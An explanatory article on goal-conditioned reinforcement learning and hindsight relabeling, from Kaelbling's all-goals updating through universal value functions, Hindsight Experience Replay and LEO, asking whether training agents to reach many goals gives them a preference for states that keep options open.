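# Hindsight Goal Relabeling and Universal Value Functions: Does Learning to Reach Any State Create a Drive for Control?

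## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions produce the most reward. Reward is a number that the designers attach to events, so a chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning aims to train an agent that can bring about any of many different outcomes on request. For example, a robot arm should push a box to whatever spot on the table someone picks.

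The idea dates to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993, and two later papers gave it its modern form. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single function to estimate how well an agent can achieve any goal from any state. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, added hindsight relabeling, which treats states the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals. Researchers still use relabeling, and *ChronoSRL* (2026) applies it to train agents without a hand-written reward for each goal.

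This kind of training can run without any task set from outside. *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses a small world, shown as pictures, with two rooms, a door between them, a switch in each room that opens or shuts the door, and a block that the agent can push. The positions of the agent and block and the state of the door give 5,728 possible pictures. Each goal is one of these pictures, and the agent reaches it when the current picture matches exactly. The list of goals starts empty. The program adds each new picture the agent comes across, and at the start of every attempt it picks one from the list for the agent to reach. After about 3 million steps, the agent had mastered all the goals. When the researchers held some pictures back from training, the agent still learned to reach 60 percent of those.

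What, if anything, does this agent want? Veeriah and colleagues say that they added no "special drive for mastery", and they point out that without a main task someone has to decide "what should drive the behavior". They chose goals either at random or by favoring those on which the agent's errors had recently been shrinking. Perhaps the agent wants to reach the last picture it was given, and wants nothing between goals. Or perhaps millions of steps spent reaching thousands of different pictures make it prefer places from which most pictures are close, such as a spot by the door switch rather than a far corner. The difference matters when the training is used to prepare an agent for something else, as Veeriah and colleagues later did with Atari games.

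### The basic terms

A corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the square the agent stands on. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as step right. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. For example, "always step right" is a policy, though it works poorly if the goal is square 1. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes both the state and the goal as inputs, so the same rule gives "right" when the goal is square 4 and "left" when it is square 1. The *commanded goal* is the goal the agent has while it is acting. In this example, the *reward* is 1 when the agent arrives at the commanded goal, which ends the attempt, and 0 everywhere else.

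The *discount* makes later rewards count for less. At a discount of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, so a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts for 0.81 now.

A *value function* gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each state onward if it follows a certain policy. For an agent that heads straight for square 4, square 3 has a value of 0.9, square 2 has 0.81 and square 1 has 0.729. A universal value function, written V(s, g), takes the goal g as a second input, so one function covers every goal. The *action-value function*, or Q-function, scores each action in each state. On square 2, a step to the right has a Q-value of 0.81. A step to the left puts the agent on square 1, three steps from the goal, and has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66. An agent with a correct Q-function can take the available action with the highest Q-value at each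 step, without planning the whole route.

The agent could estimate these numbers by walking the corridor many times and averaging the results. *Bootstrapping* is a shortcut that updates one estimate from another. Say the agent's current estimate for square 2 is 0.81, and it steps from square 1 to square 2. It can then set its estimate for square 1 to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 without finishing the walk. But any error in the 0.81 carries over to the new estimate.

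A *replay buffer* stores short records of past steps, such as "on square 2, stepped right, landed on square 3". The learning algorithm draws records from the buffer and learns from them again. In the two-room world, the algorithm drew 32 records and 16 goals for every step the agent took.

*Off-policy learning* means learning about one way of acting from experience gathered by another. The step from square 2 to square 3 may have been recorded while the agent was trying to reach square 4. The record is equally useful for learning to reach square 3, because a step in the corridor has the same effect whatever the agent's goal. Veeriah and colleagues also trained a comparison agent with the same network and the same number of updates, but it learned only about the goal it was pursuing at the time and struggled to master any goal.

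### What a goal is worth

All the worked examples from here on use one convention. A goal that lies d steps away is worth 0.9 to the power d, times the chance p of reaching it:

V(s, g) = 0.9^d × p

An unreachable goal is worth 0, and a goal the current state already satisfies is worth 1. A goal three steps away is worth 0.729 if success is certain, and about 0.36 if the chance of success is 50%.

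Published work uses other scales, but this mostly makes no difference. For example, Veeriah and colleagues gave their agent a reward of −0.1 for every step that did not reach the goal and used a discount of 0.99. All values are then zero or negative, and an unreachable goal has a value of −10. Adding 10 to each value and then dividing by 10 gives 0.99 to the power d − 1 for a goal d steps away, which is the same kind of curve with a gentler slope.

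What does make a difference is the definition of "reaching". Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, distinguish three definitions in common use. An agent may earn reward every time it visits the goal, or only if it is there at one exact moment, or on its first arrival within some time window, with less reward for later arrivals. They prove that the best policy can differ between the three even in the same environment. Their example is a river that the agent can try to jump, with an 8 percent chance of success, or cross by a slower bridge. Suppose the bridge takes ten steps and a failed jump ends the attempt. Under the convention here the bridge is worth 0.35 and the jump 0.07, so the agent should walk. If only arrival on the very first step earned reward, it would have to jump. The convention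 here is closest to the time-window definition, with no limit on the window. (Modirshanechi and colleagues start discounting one step later, which changes no ranking between goals still to be reached.)

### Means and ends

Philosophers distinguish what is good as a means from what is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by asking why it is good to help others in need. Helping is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The chain of reasons eventually ends with something that "just is" good, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from it.

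The earlier items have *instrumental value*, meaning that people value them as a means to something else. The last one has intrinsic value, which the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* also calls *terminal value*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies the same distinction to artificial agents, distinguishing final goals from intermediary goals that an agent pursues for instrumental reasons.

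The encyclopedia discusses what is good. Applied to an agent in a corridor, "instrumental" and "terminal" can only describe what steers its choices, not whether it feels anything. Square 3 is worth 0.9 when the goal is square 4 and 0.81 when the goal is square 1. Its value is instrumental because it depends entirely on the goal. Square 3 would have terminal value for the agent if the agent kept favouring it whatever the goal, even when that made the goal harder to reach.

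### Three things a "drive" could mean

People who say that goal-reaching agents acquire a drive toward reachable states may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean skill on command, the ability to reach a goal when given one. The agent in the two-room world has this skill. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a form of control, because under a good goal-conditioned policy the agent's future path depends heavily on the commanded goal. This description covers what happens after a command and leaves open what the agent would do without one.

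Or they may mean unrewarded behaviour, which is activity that no outside task calls for. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an algorithm with a single goal and no external reward. The agent explores widely until it finds the goal, then exploits what it has learned. An observer could easily take the exploration for curiosity.

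The strongest meaning is a *preference for control*, a tendency to choose states from which many goals can be reached even when the current goal does not call for it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiker on a mountain, who can pick one of many trails and walk down it ("actively exerting control") or climb to the peak and stay there with every trail still open ("being in control"). A hiker with skill on command can walk down whichever trail someone names, while a hiker with a preference for control tends to climb to the peak even when nobody has asked for that.

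Researchers can build such an agent on purpose. The policy in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) is rewarded for visiting states of high potential empowerment, roughly those from which an agent could most influence what happens later. The open question is whether ordinary training to reach goals produces the same tendency when the reward doesn't include it.

Suppose an agent's commanded goal is the kitchen, which is two steps away through either a hall with five doors or a pantry with two. With a discount of 0.9 per step, each route is worth 0.81. If the agent always takes the hall, that is only weak evidence that it prefers control, because it had to break the tie somehow. If the hall route instead takes three steps, it is worth 0.729, and an agent that still takes it gives up some of its chance of arriving promptly to pass through a better-connected room. That looks like a preference for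 control. But if the pantry door sticks one time in five and leaves the agent shut in, the pantry route is worth only 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65. The hall is then the better route, and an agent could choose it simply because it is good at reaching the kitchen.

Unrewarded behaviour can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an agent moves at random between a hall and four closets that open only onto the hall. It spends half its time in the hall because every trip between closets passes through it. An observer counting visits could wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the hall, even though it has no preferences.

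Nobody disputes that agents acquire the skill. People disagree about the other two meanings, which concern why agents explore without external rewards and whether practice on many goals gives them a preference for control.

On one view, goal-reaching is a skill that the agent uses on command, and its learned values are estimates of how to get to places that don't favour any place until the agent is given a goal. On this view, exploration without reward comes from particular parts of the training method, such as the rule for picking goals, and isn't evidence of a general preference for keeping options open.

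The opposing view is that training on many goals favours a preference for control, because an agent that must be ready to pursue any of thousands of goals does better from states close to most of them. Unrewarded exploration may be an early form of this preference, which could persist when the agent moves on to other tasks.

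## One value function for every goal

When the agent in the corridor steps from square 2 to square 3, it can learn something about every goal, including the ones it wasn't heading for. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, built an algorithm on this idea. It keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and goal. The entry DG(s, a, g) estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from state s to goal g if it begins with action a and then takes the best route. There is no reward. After each step, which takes the agent from s to a new state s′, the algorithm updates the entry:

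DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) × DG(s, a, g) + α × (1 + the smallest DG(s′, a′, g) over all actions a′)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. In the corridor, going right from square 2 takes the agent to square 3, which is one step from square 4. The move therefore completes a one-step route to square 3 and begins a two-step route to square 4. It also begins a three-step route to square 1, because the agent would have to turn around.

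Kaelbling's companion paper from the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the name *all-goals updating* to correcting the entries for every goal after every step. The goal, in Kaelbling's words, is "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". The extra updates don't help with the goal the agent is currently pursuing, but they help when the goal changes. With changing goals, the method needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning.

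The drawback is the size of the table. For the two-room world with its 5,728 pictures, the table would cover nearly 33 million pairs of picture and goal, with an entry for every action in each pair, and each step would require 5,728 updates. Kaelbling suggested updating only some of the goals at each step. She also tried storing distances only to nearby states and a few landmarks. That version ran more than three times as fast and learned more quickly at first, but it ended up with somewhat worse routes.

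Another weakness of counting steps is that any chance of being trapped for good makes the expected count infinite. The pantry door sticks one time in five and shuts the agent in permanently, so the pantry route has the same expected count as it would if the door always stuck. Under the discounted convention used here, the route is worth 0.65, and it would be worth 0 if the door always stuck. Later work mostly used discounted rewards.

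### Many learners on one robot

In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) gave a robot many separate learners, called demons, that each learn one value function. Each function is defined by a policy, a reward, a rule for when to stop counting reward, and a final reward given when the counting stops. None of these has to match the robot's real task. In a race, for example, one demon could predict how long the race will last, while another could predict when the racer will get home for dinner. Each demon stops counting at a different moment, without interrupting the race.

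A discount of 0.9 can also be read as a 10 percent chance, at every step, that no more reward will be counted.

Some demons only make predictions, such as how soon the robot will hit a wall. Control demons learn how to bring something about. In one experiment, the robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each. From this experience, eight control demons learned simultaneously, each to maximize the reading of a different sensor, and all eight learned to do so almost perfectly. A single demon that steered the robot while it learned took about 25,000 steps, so training eight one after another would have taken about twice as long.

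In another experiment, the robot wandered at random around a pen for eight and a half hours while a lamp shone from one side. The researchers then put it in the middle, facing away from the lamp, and gave control to a demon that had learned from the recorded wandering to seek light. The robot usually turned at once and drove to the lamp.

The demon learned its values for seeking light from hours of random movement, and those values had no effect on the robot's movements until someone gave the demon control. An agent can evidently learn values for reaching a goal without pursuing that goal. This doesn't settle how an agent behaves when its own values guide its actions throughout training, as they do in most later work.

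Horde's demons learned separately, so a new goal needed a new demon, even if an existing one had already mastered a nearby goal.

### One network for all goals

Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate learners with one function, V(s, g; θ), where θ is the adjustable weights of a neural network. They described it as an "infinite Horde". Nearby goals usually have similar values, just as nearby states do, so a network that takes the goal as an input can estimate values for goals it has never trained on. The researchers sidestepped "the thorny issue of where goals come from". In most of their experiments, they picked states to use as goals.

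Two rules define the goal "reach state g":

- The *pseudo-reward* is 1 for a step that enters g and 0 for every other step.
- The *pseudo-discount* is 0 at g and equals the environment's ordinary discount everywhere else.

The prefix "pseudo" means that the environment itself doesn't give this reward or stop just because the agent reaches g. A pseudo-discount of 0 means that nothing after arrival counts, so the agent can't collect more reward by staying at the goal. The agent gets no pseudo-reward for entering g if the environment ends the attempt there, for instance because g is a deadly square.

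An agent can learn the corresponding action-values with a form of Q-learning. It takes a recorded step from s to s′ by action a, picks any goal g, and updates:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a, g) + α × (r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′, g) over all actions a′)

Here r is the pseudo-reward and γ is the pseudo-discount at s′. The update assumes the agent will take the best next action for g, whatever it actually did next, so this is off-policy learning.

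These rules give the full reward of 1 for the last step, but the convention here discounts that step too. Setting the reward on arrival to 0.9 makes the numbers agree. The step from square 2 to square 3 then gives a new estimate of 0.9 for goal 3. For goal 4, the step brings no reward, but the best value on square 3 is 0.9, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For goal 1, the best value on square 3 is 0.81, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, while a step to the left would be worth 0.9.

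Schaul and colleagues point out that V(s, g) is then roughly the chance that an agent trying to get from s to g will succeed, with late arrivals counting for less. A high value means that the agent would probably reach g soon if it tried, but doesn't imply that it will try.

### Filling in a table of states and goals

The simplest design joins the descriptions of the state and the goal into one input for a single network. Schaul and colleagues call this the *concatenated* architecture. Their *two-stream* architecture uses two networks, one that turns the state into a short list of n numbers and one that does the same for the goal. These lists are called *embeddings*. A simple formula, usually the dot product, then combines them. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results.

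The two-stream design allows a shortcut in training, which has two stages:

1. Lay out the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. Then find a list of n numbers for every row and every column so that their dot products reproduce the table as closely as possible. Mathematicians call this a factorization of rank n. It works even if many cells are empty, and it takes no account of what the states and goals look like.
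2. Train one network to produce each row's list from a description of the state, and the other to produce each column's list from a description of the goal. The networks can then handle states and goals that weren't in the table.

Schaul and colleagues found this between 10 and 100 times faster than training the whole system in one go.

For the corridor, the table has four rows and four columns, and each cell holds 0.9 to the power of the distance between the two squares. If the rank n is 1, every square gets a single number, and the estimate for each cell is the product of its two squares' numbers. The best fit is about 0.915 for the two end squares and 0.962 for the two middle ones, which are close to more goals. If an agent on square 2 is told to go to square 1, the estimated value is about 0.84 for square 1 (0.915 × 0.915) and about 0.88 for square 3 (0.962 × 0.915). The agent therefore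 steps right, away from its goal, and it would head for the middle of the corridor whatever the goal was.

This happens only because the network is too small to tell the goals apart, though an observer would call it a preference for control. With two numbers per square, the agent steps in the right direction for every goal, even though some of its values are still off by about 0.05.

Schaul and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a grid of four connected rooms. The quality of the agent's choices leveled off at a low rank, but its values kept getting more accurate as the rank rose. In a rank-3 version, the first number seemed to separate interior squares from corner squares, and the other two together seemed to encode the room. So a universal value function can contain something close to a general score for how well placed a state is. In the corridor, that score does harm only when there is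 too little other information to outweigh it.

### How well it generalized in 2015

The researchers scored the agent's choices with a measure called *policy quality*, on which 1 means optimal behavior and 0 means acting at random. The experiments were small, and most took place in grids. In one kind of grid, Lava World, touching a lava block kills the agent and a door teleports it to the next room.

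At rank 7, the agent reached about 90 percent policy quality. The researchers then trained the two networks using a random half of the squares in a one-room Lava World as goals and tested them on the other half. The estimates for the unseen goals were good enough to be useful, but the test was fairly easy because most of those goals were close to training goals.

A harder test placed all the training goals in three of the four rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was 24 percent, plus or minus 8, which is clearly better than acting at random but far from mastery. The agent had some help, because it had already encountered the fourth room's squares as states, and the two networks shared some early layers, so part of what one had learned about states carried over to goals.

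In those tests, the researchers supplied correct values to train on. A real agent has to learn them from experience, and Schaul and colleagues tried two ways to do this. One was to train a small Horde first and use its estimates to fill in the table. With 12 demons in a three-room Lava World, the mean squared error was 0.6 on the 12 training goals and 0.4 on 25 unseen ones, which they considered adequate given how unbalanced the data were.

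They used the same approach on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where eating each pellet was a separate goal. They trained 150 demons directly from the screen image, built the universal function from 29 of them, and compared its estimates for five other pellets with those of the pellets' own demons. The maps of values looked alike. They tested how well the agent would play only in informal experiments, which suggested that its choices were "decent".

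The other way was to skip the Horde and train the universal function by bootstrapping from its own estimates. This was prone to instability, because an error in one estimate can spread to other states and goals. Much smaller updates sometimes helped but slowed learning. The researchers also replaced the dot product with the discount raised to the power of the distance between the two embeddings. This gives the same curve as 0.9^d, with that distance in place of the number of steps, and keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. In a two-room Lava World, the agent then generalized well as long as it had trained on about a quarter of all state-goal pairs, though it never reached full policy quality.

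### Updating 512 goals at once

An agent with a universal value function can learn about every goal from every step, but this is slow if the network has to run once per goal. Most researchers therefore trained on only one or a few goals per step, often chosen by hindsight relabeling.

Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, returned to Kaelbling's all-goals updating and made it need much less computation. Their method, LEO ("Learning Everything all at Once"), uses a network that takes only the state as input and outputs a grid of Q-values, with a row for every goal and a column for every action. After each step, the program checks which goals the new state satisfies, then applies the Q-learning update to all the rows in one pass through the network. To pursue a goal, the agent reads only that goal's row. *Scaling All-Goals Updates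 in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) had used a similar design for navigation, with each location on the screen as a goal.

With 512 goals, LEO ran 34 percent slower than training on a single goal. Relabeling every step with each of the 512 goals was 264 times slower than LEO.

The test environment was Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and descends through a dungeon. The game generates a new world for every attempt, which would make reaching one exact state a useless goal, so Matthews and colleagues used conditions such as holding five pieces of wood, standing next to a cow or owning a stone pickaxe. Many different states can meet the same condition, and a state can meet many conditions at once, though some exclude each other, since the agent can't hold both exactly four and exactly five pieces of wood. The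 full game has 512 goals, and a simpler version called Craftax-Classic has 136. The agent is told to pursue only goals that it has already come across.

Training adds up the errors in the value estimates for all 512 goals, but not the values themselves, so the agent gets no reward for being somewhere from which it can reach many of the goals. If it comes to favor such places, something else must be the cause, perhaps the network that all the goals share.

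On the full game, LEO did clearly better on average than the methods that learn only about the commanded goal, and it made progress on many hard goals, but it did worse than those methods on some easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute the worse results to *late fusion*, meaning that the agent uses the goal only at the end, to pick a row. A universal value function gets the goal as an input, so it can devote all its computation to that goal. LEO's shared network has to spread its computation over 512 goals, and 511 of the results are then thrown away.

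Their repair, Dual LEO, trains a LEO network and an ordinary universal value function side by side on the same experience. One version chooses actions using a weighted average of the two, with 30 percent of the weight on LEO. Suppose the agent has never got coal on command but has sometimes picked it up by accident. The universal function's values for coal are still close to 0, but LEO has learned rough values from the accidents, 0.2 for going left and 0.1 for going right. The averages are about 0.06 and 0.03, so the agent goes left and sometimes finds coal. The universal function learns from these successes. Once its values reach, say, 0.5 for left and 0.8 for right, the averages are 0.41 and 0.59, and the agent goes right.

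This is roughly what happened in training. For the goal of holding one piece of coal, the LEO half learned early but never became good at it, and the universal half later became much better. Trained alone, the universal function never reached that goal. After 50 million steps in Craftax-Classic, only the LEO half could reach the nine hardest goals that Dual LEO had begun to solve.

The table shows this version's success rates after a billion steps, averaged over five runs. Where an entry is a range, it spans the rates for four separate goals, one for each side the object can be on.

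| Goal | Craftax-Classic | Full Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one piece of wood | 100% | 100% |
| Own a stone pickaxe | 91% | 87% |
| Stand next to a zombie | 99% | 66–69% |
| Hold one piece of coal | 98% | 57% |
| Hold five pieces of coal | 41% | 0% |
| Stand next to a diamond | 34–36% | 1–2% |
| Own an iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% |
| Reach dungeon level 1 | no such goal | 20% |
| Reach dungeon level 2 | no such goal | 0% |

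A second version did better still. It trains its policy directly with PPO, a common method, and nudges that policy toward the actions LEO rates highest. On the full game, its average success rate was far above every other method's in the comparison. In Craftax-Classic it was only slightly ahead, and PPO without LEO also did fairly well.

The number of goals seems to explain much of this difference. When the researchers trained agents on random subsets of the 512 goals, PPO's average success fell steadily as the set grew, while LEO's leveled off at around 150 goals. A few goals became easier as the set grew. For example, agents were more likely to get a stone pickaxe when they had many other goals, perhaps because pursuing those goals took them to useful places.

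The instability that Schaul and colleagues encountered still occurs. LEO's value estimates often grew without limit until Matthews and colleagues restricted them to between 0 and 1.

LEO also gives up the main attraction of the 2015 design, because it treats each goal on a fixed list separately and has no estimate for any other goal. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, any point on the floor could be a goal, so the researchers rounded each goal to the nearest point on a grid. LEO beat the other methods in a small maze and roughly matched the best of them in a larger one. The researchers don't expect rounding to work when a goal takes many numbers to describe, because the grid would need far too many points.

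## How hindsight relabeling turns failures into training successes

Hindsight relabeling learns from each step about a handful of goals that the agent went on to reach, rather than about every goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain the idea with hockey. A player shoots and the puck misses the net to the right. An ordinary algorithm learns little except that the shot missed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit the spot where the puck went.

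"Hindsight Experience Replay" describes a way to train robots with the simplest possible reward, one that only separates success from failure. The usual alternative is to reward partial progress, but such rewards get complicated. One that other researchers designed for stacking bricks had five terms, whose weights they had to balance carefully. With the simple reward, though, an untrained robot almost never succeeds, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

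### The algorithm

An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. Hindsight Experience Replay repeats these steps:

1. Pick a starting state and a commanded goal. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, following its goal-conditioned policy with some random variation.
2. Store each step in the replay buffer with the commanded goal and the reward.
3. Choose one or more achieved goals. The simplest choice is the goal that the episode's last state satisfies. Store another copy of each step with the achieved goal in place of the commanded one.
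4. Recompute the reward in each copy, as if the agent had been pursuing the new goal all along.
5. Draw random records from the buffer, originals and copies alike, and update the value function with an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

The copies keep the original states and actions. Only the goal and the reward change.

### A four-bit example

The first test in the 2017 paper is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit per step and has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets as many steps as there are bits. (The paper uses a reward of −1 for every step short of the target. The example here keeps the earlier convention of 0.9 on arrival and 0 otherwise.)

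Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the commanded goal is 1011. An untrained agent flips bits 1, 2, 4 and 2 again, which leaves it on 1001. It has failed by one bit. Relabeling replaces 1011 with 1001:

| Step | Before | Flip | After | Reward if the goal is 1011 | Reward if the goal is 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | bit 1 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1000 | bit 2 | 1100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1100 | bit 4 | 1101 | 0 | 0 |
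| 4 | 1101 | bit 2 | 1001 | 0 | 0.9 |

Suppose all the agent's estimates start at 0 and each update completely replaces the old estimate. For the commanded goal, every update gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one flip to another.

For the goal 1001, the updates can start from the end of the episode. Step 4 gets an estimate of 0.9. Step 3 leads to a row where the best known action is worth 0.9, so its estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Step 2 gets 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and step 1 gets about 0.656.

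The first three numbers are correct, but the estimate for step 1 is too low. The agent wasted two steps flipping bit 2 and flipping it back, when flipping bit 4 on 1000 would have reached the goal immediately. Once the buffer contains a record of this shortcut, Q-learning can raise the estimate for step 1 to its correct value of 0.81.

The agent still has no record of reaching 1011, so the neural network has to generalize. After enough relabeled episodes with different goals, it can learn a rule (flip a bit that differs from the goal) and apply it to rows the agent has never reached.

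### Why swapping the goal is legitimate

As in the corridor, an action has the same effect whatever the agent's goal, so a record stays true when the goal changes. That would not hold in a game against an opponent who hears the agent's goal and moves to block it, because the same action would then have different results under different goals.

The learning method also has to be off-policy, because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a different goal. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, call relabeled data "extremely off-policy". Records in a replay buffer normally come from a slightly earlier version of the policy, which acts much like the current one, but a relabeled record contains a goal that the policy never received. Methods that add up rewards over several recorded steps before bootstrapping therefore need a correction. Relabeling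 can also make a lucky outcome look reliable, though Plappert and colleagues had not seen this cause trouble in practice.

The algorithm also needs a known map from states to the goals they satisfy, which Andrychowicz and colleagues write as m(s). In the bit example, each row is its own goal, so the map changes nothing. For a robot arm pushing a box, the state includes the angle and speed of every joint, but the goal is only a position for the box, so m(s) returns only the box's position. Plappert and colleagues built this into a set of public test environments. At each step, the software returns both the commanded goal and the achieved goal, and it can compute the reward for any other goal.

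### What the 2017 experiments found

A row of 13 bits has 8,192 possible settings. An untrained agent sees at most 14 of them in an episode, so it hits the target by luck less than once in 500 episodes. Deep Q-learning could solve rows of at most 13 bits on its own, but with relabeling it easily solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about a quadrillion settings. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a bonus for exploring new states would not have helped, because the agent already saw plenty of different settings and there were too many to search.

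The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, and three tasks:

- *Pushing*: move a box to a target on the table with the fingers locked.
- *Sliding*: hit a puck so that it slides across a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the robot's reach.
- *Pick-and-place*: grasp a box and hold it at a target in the air.

The robot learned with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements. One network estimates action-values, and another learns to choose actions with high estimated values. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rare states brought some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With relabeling, the robot learned all three almost perfectly. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

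To make pick-and-place easier to learn, the researchers started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table.

They also compared four ways of choosing achieved goals, where k is the number of relabeled copies of each step:

- *Final* uses the state at the end of the episode.
- *Future* uses k random states that came after the step in the same episode.
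- *Episode* uses k random states from anywhere in the same episode.
- *Random* uses k random states from the whole of training so far.

For step 2 of the bit example, *future* could choose 1100, 1101 or 1001. With 1100 as the goal, step 2 succeeds immediately. *Episode* could also choose 0000, which the agent had already left and never returned to.

Every strategy except *random* solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. Only *future* also solved sliding almost perfectly, so the most useful goals were ones the agent was about to reach. *Future* worked best with a k of 4 or 8. Above 8, performance got worse because too few records still had commanded goals.

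Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot for reducing the distance between the object and the target. This failed on all three tasks, with or without relabeling. They suggest that such a reward doesn't quite match success and that it penalizes clumsy early attempts. In some runs, the robot learned not to touch the box. But a year later, Plappert and colleagues got relabeling to work with distance-based rewards on similar tasks, though the simple reward still did better. They also tested a robot hand with 24 joints, which learned to turn blocks and eggs with some success but had more trouble with a pen.

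Finally, the researchers moved the pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a physical robot, which had to estimate the box's position from camera images. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact positions and couldn't handle small errors. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about a centimeter, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

### Where the training goals come from

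With k = 4, four out of every five records in the buffer have goals taken from the agent's own history. The outside task selects only the commanded goals, which fill the remaining fifth of the buffer and influence where the agent goes.

In one experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues commanded the same goal in every episode. Relabeling still helped a great deal, because it let the robot practice on the other outcomes it produced. The robot learned faster when the commanded goals varied, so the researchers recommend training on many goals even if only one matters.

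The resulting goals start with what a clumsy agent does by accident, such as nudging a box a few centimeters, and get harder as the agent improves, without anyone designing the mix. As with LEO, the agent gets no reward for being close to many goals.

Researchers can make other goals affect the agent's actions more directly. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GCHR* that relabeling alone leaves much of the agent's experience unused. An agent that copies only actions that once led from its current state to the commanded goal has nothing to copy if it has never reached that goal from that state. Their method also pulls the policy toward an average of the actions it would take for other goals the agent has visited. An agent trained this way acts partly as if it had several goals at once, but only because the researchers added a training term with that effect to speed up learning.

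### From goal states to goal sets

The 2017 robots had a single map from states to goals, fixed before training. Later benchmarks often use the full state as the goal, which avoids having to decide which parts of the state matter. But a robot can then put a cube in exactly the right place and still fail because its arm position doesn't match the recorded goal.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, let the user decide after training. Their agent receives a recorded state g and a *query* q, which is a list of ones and zeros marking the parts of the state that count. The distance from a new state s′ to the goal is the average squared difference over the marked parts:

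d(s′, g) = sum of qᵢ × (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ÷ number of ones in q

The agent succeeds if this distance is small enough. Suppose a state has four numbers: two for the cube's position, one for the gripper's height and one for how far the gripper is open. The recorded state is (3, 5, 2, 0) and the robot reaches (3, 5, 9, 1). With the query (1, 1, 0, 0), the distance is 0 and the robot has succeeded. With (1, 1, 1, 1), the distance is (49 + 1) ÷ 4 = 12.5 and the robot has failed. One achieved state can therefore serve as an example of success for many goals. During training, the program pairs each relabeled goal with a random query.

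The researchers tested this on fixed sets of recordings with five learning algorithms. On tasks that involved moving objects, the method raised average success from 24.5 percent with full-state goals to 55.0 percent. Agents trained only on the parts of the state that the official test uses reached 60.6 percent, but they can't switch to another kind of goal without retraining. In a simple maze where the state is little more than a position, the method made almost no difference. In a maze for a four-legged robot, it lowered success by about 30 percentage points with two of the five algorithms.

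In one successful run, after the cube had reached its target, a network trained on full-state goals still estimated that the goal was almost as far away as possible. Estimates of how much an agent can reach from a given state depend heavily on what counts as reaching a goal.

### Inferring what a robot did

When the goal is an instruction in words, there is no ready-made map from a video of a robot arm to the instructions it satisfies. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to supply that map. The robot's policy is another large model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

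The new method builds on GRPO, a training method in which the robot attempts the same instruction several times, here eight, and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. If all eight fail, there are no differences to learn from. When a group does badly, the new method gives the video of one failed attempt to the vision-language model, which outputs either an instruction that the robot did carry out or "Nothing". If it outputs an instruction, the model then scores all eight attempts against it, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the result is unclear.

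These attempts are off-policy, and GRPO needs a correction for that. The exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios across all steps so far. Over a long episode, the product shrinks almost to zero; its median was about 2 in a trillion. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94. This introduces a small bias but keeps the training stable.

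They tested the method on a physical robot arm, instructing it to put a green container in a bowl. At first the robot never succeeded, and it often grabbed a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 training attempts, it succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for GRPO alone. In simulation, the method needed about a fifth as many attempts as GRPO to reach the same performance.

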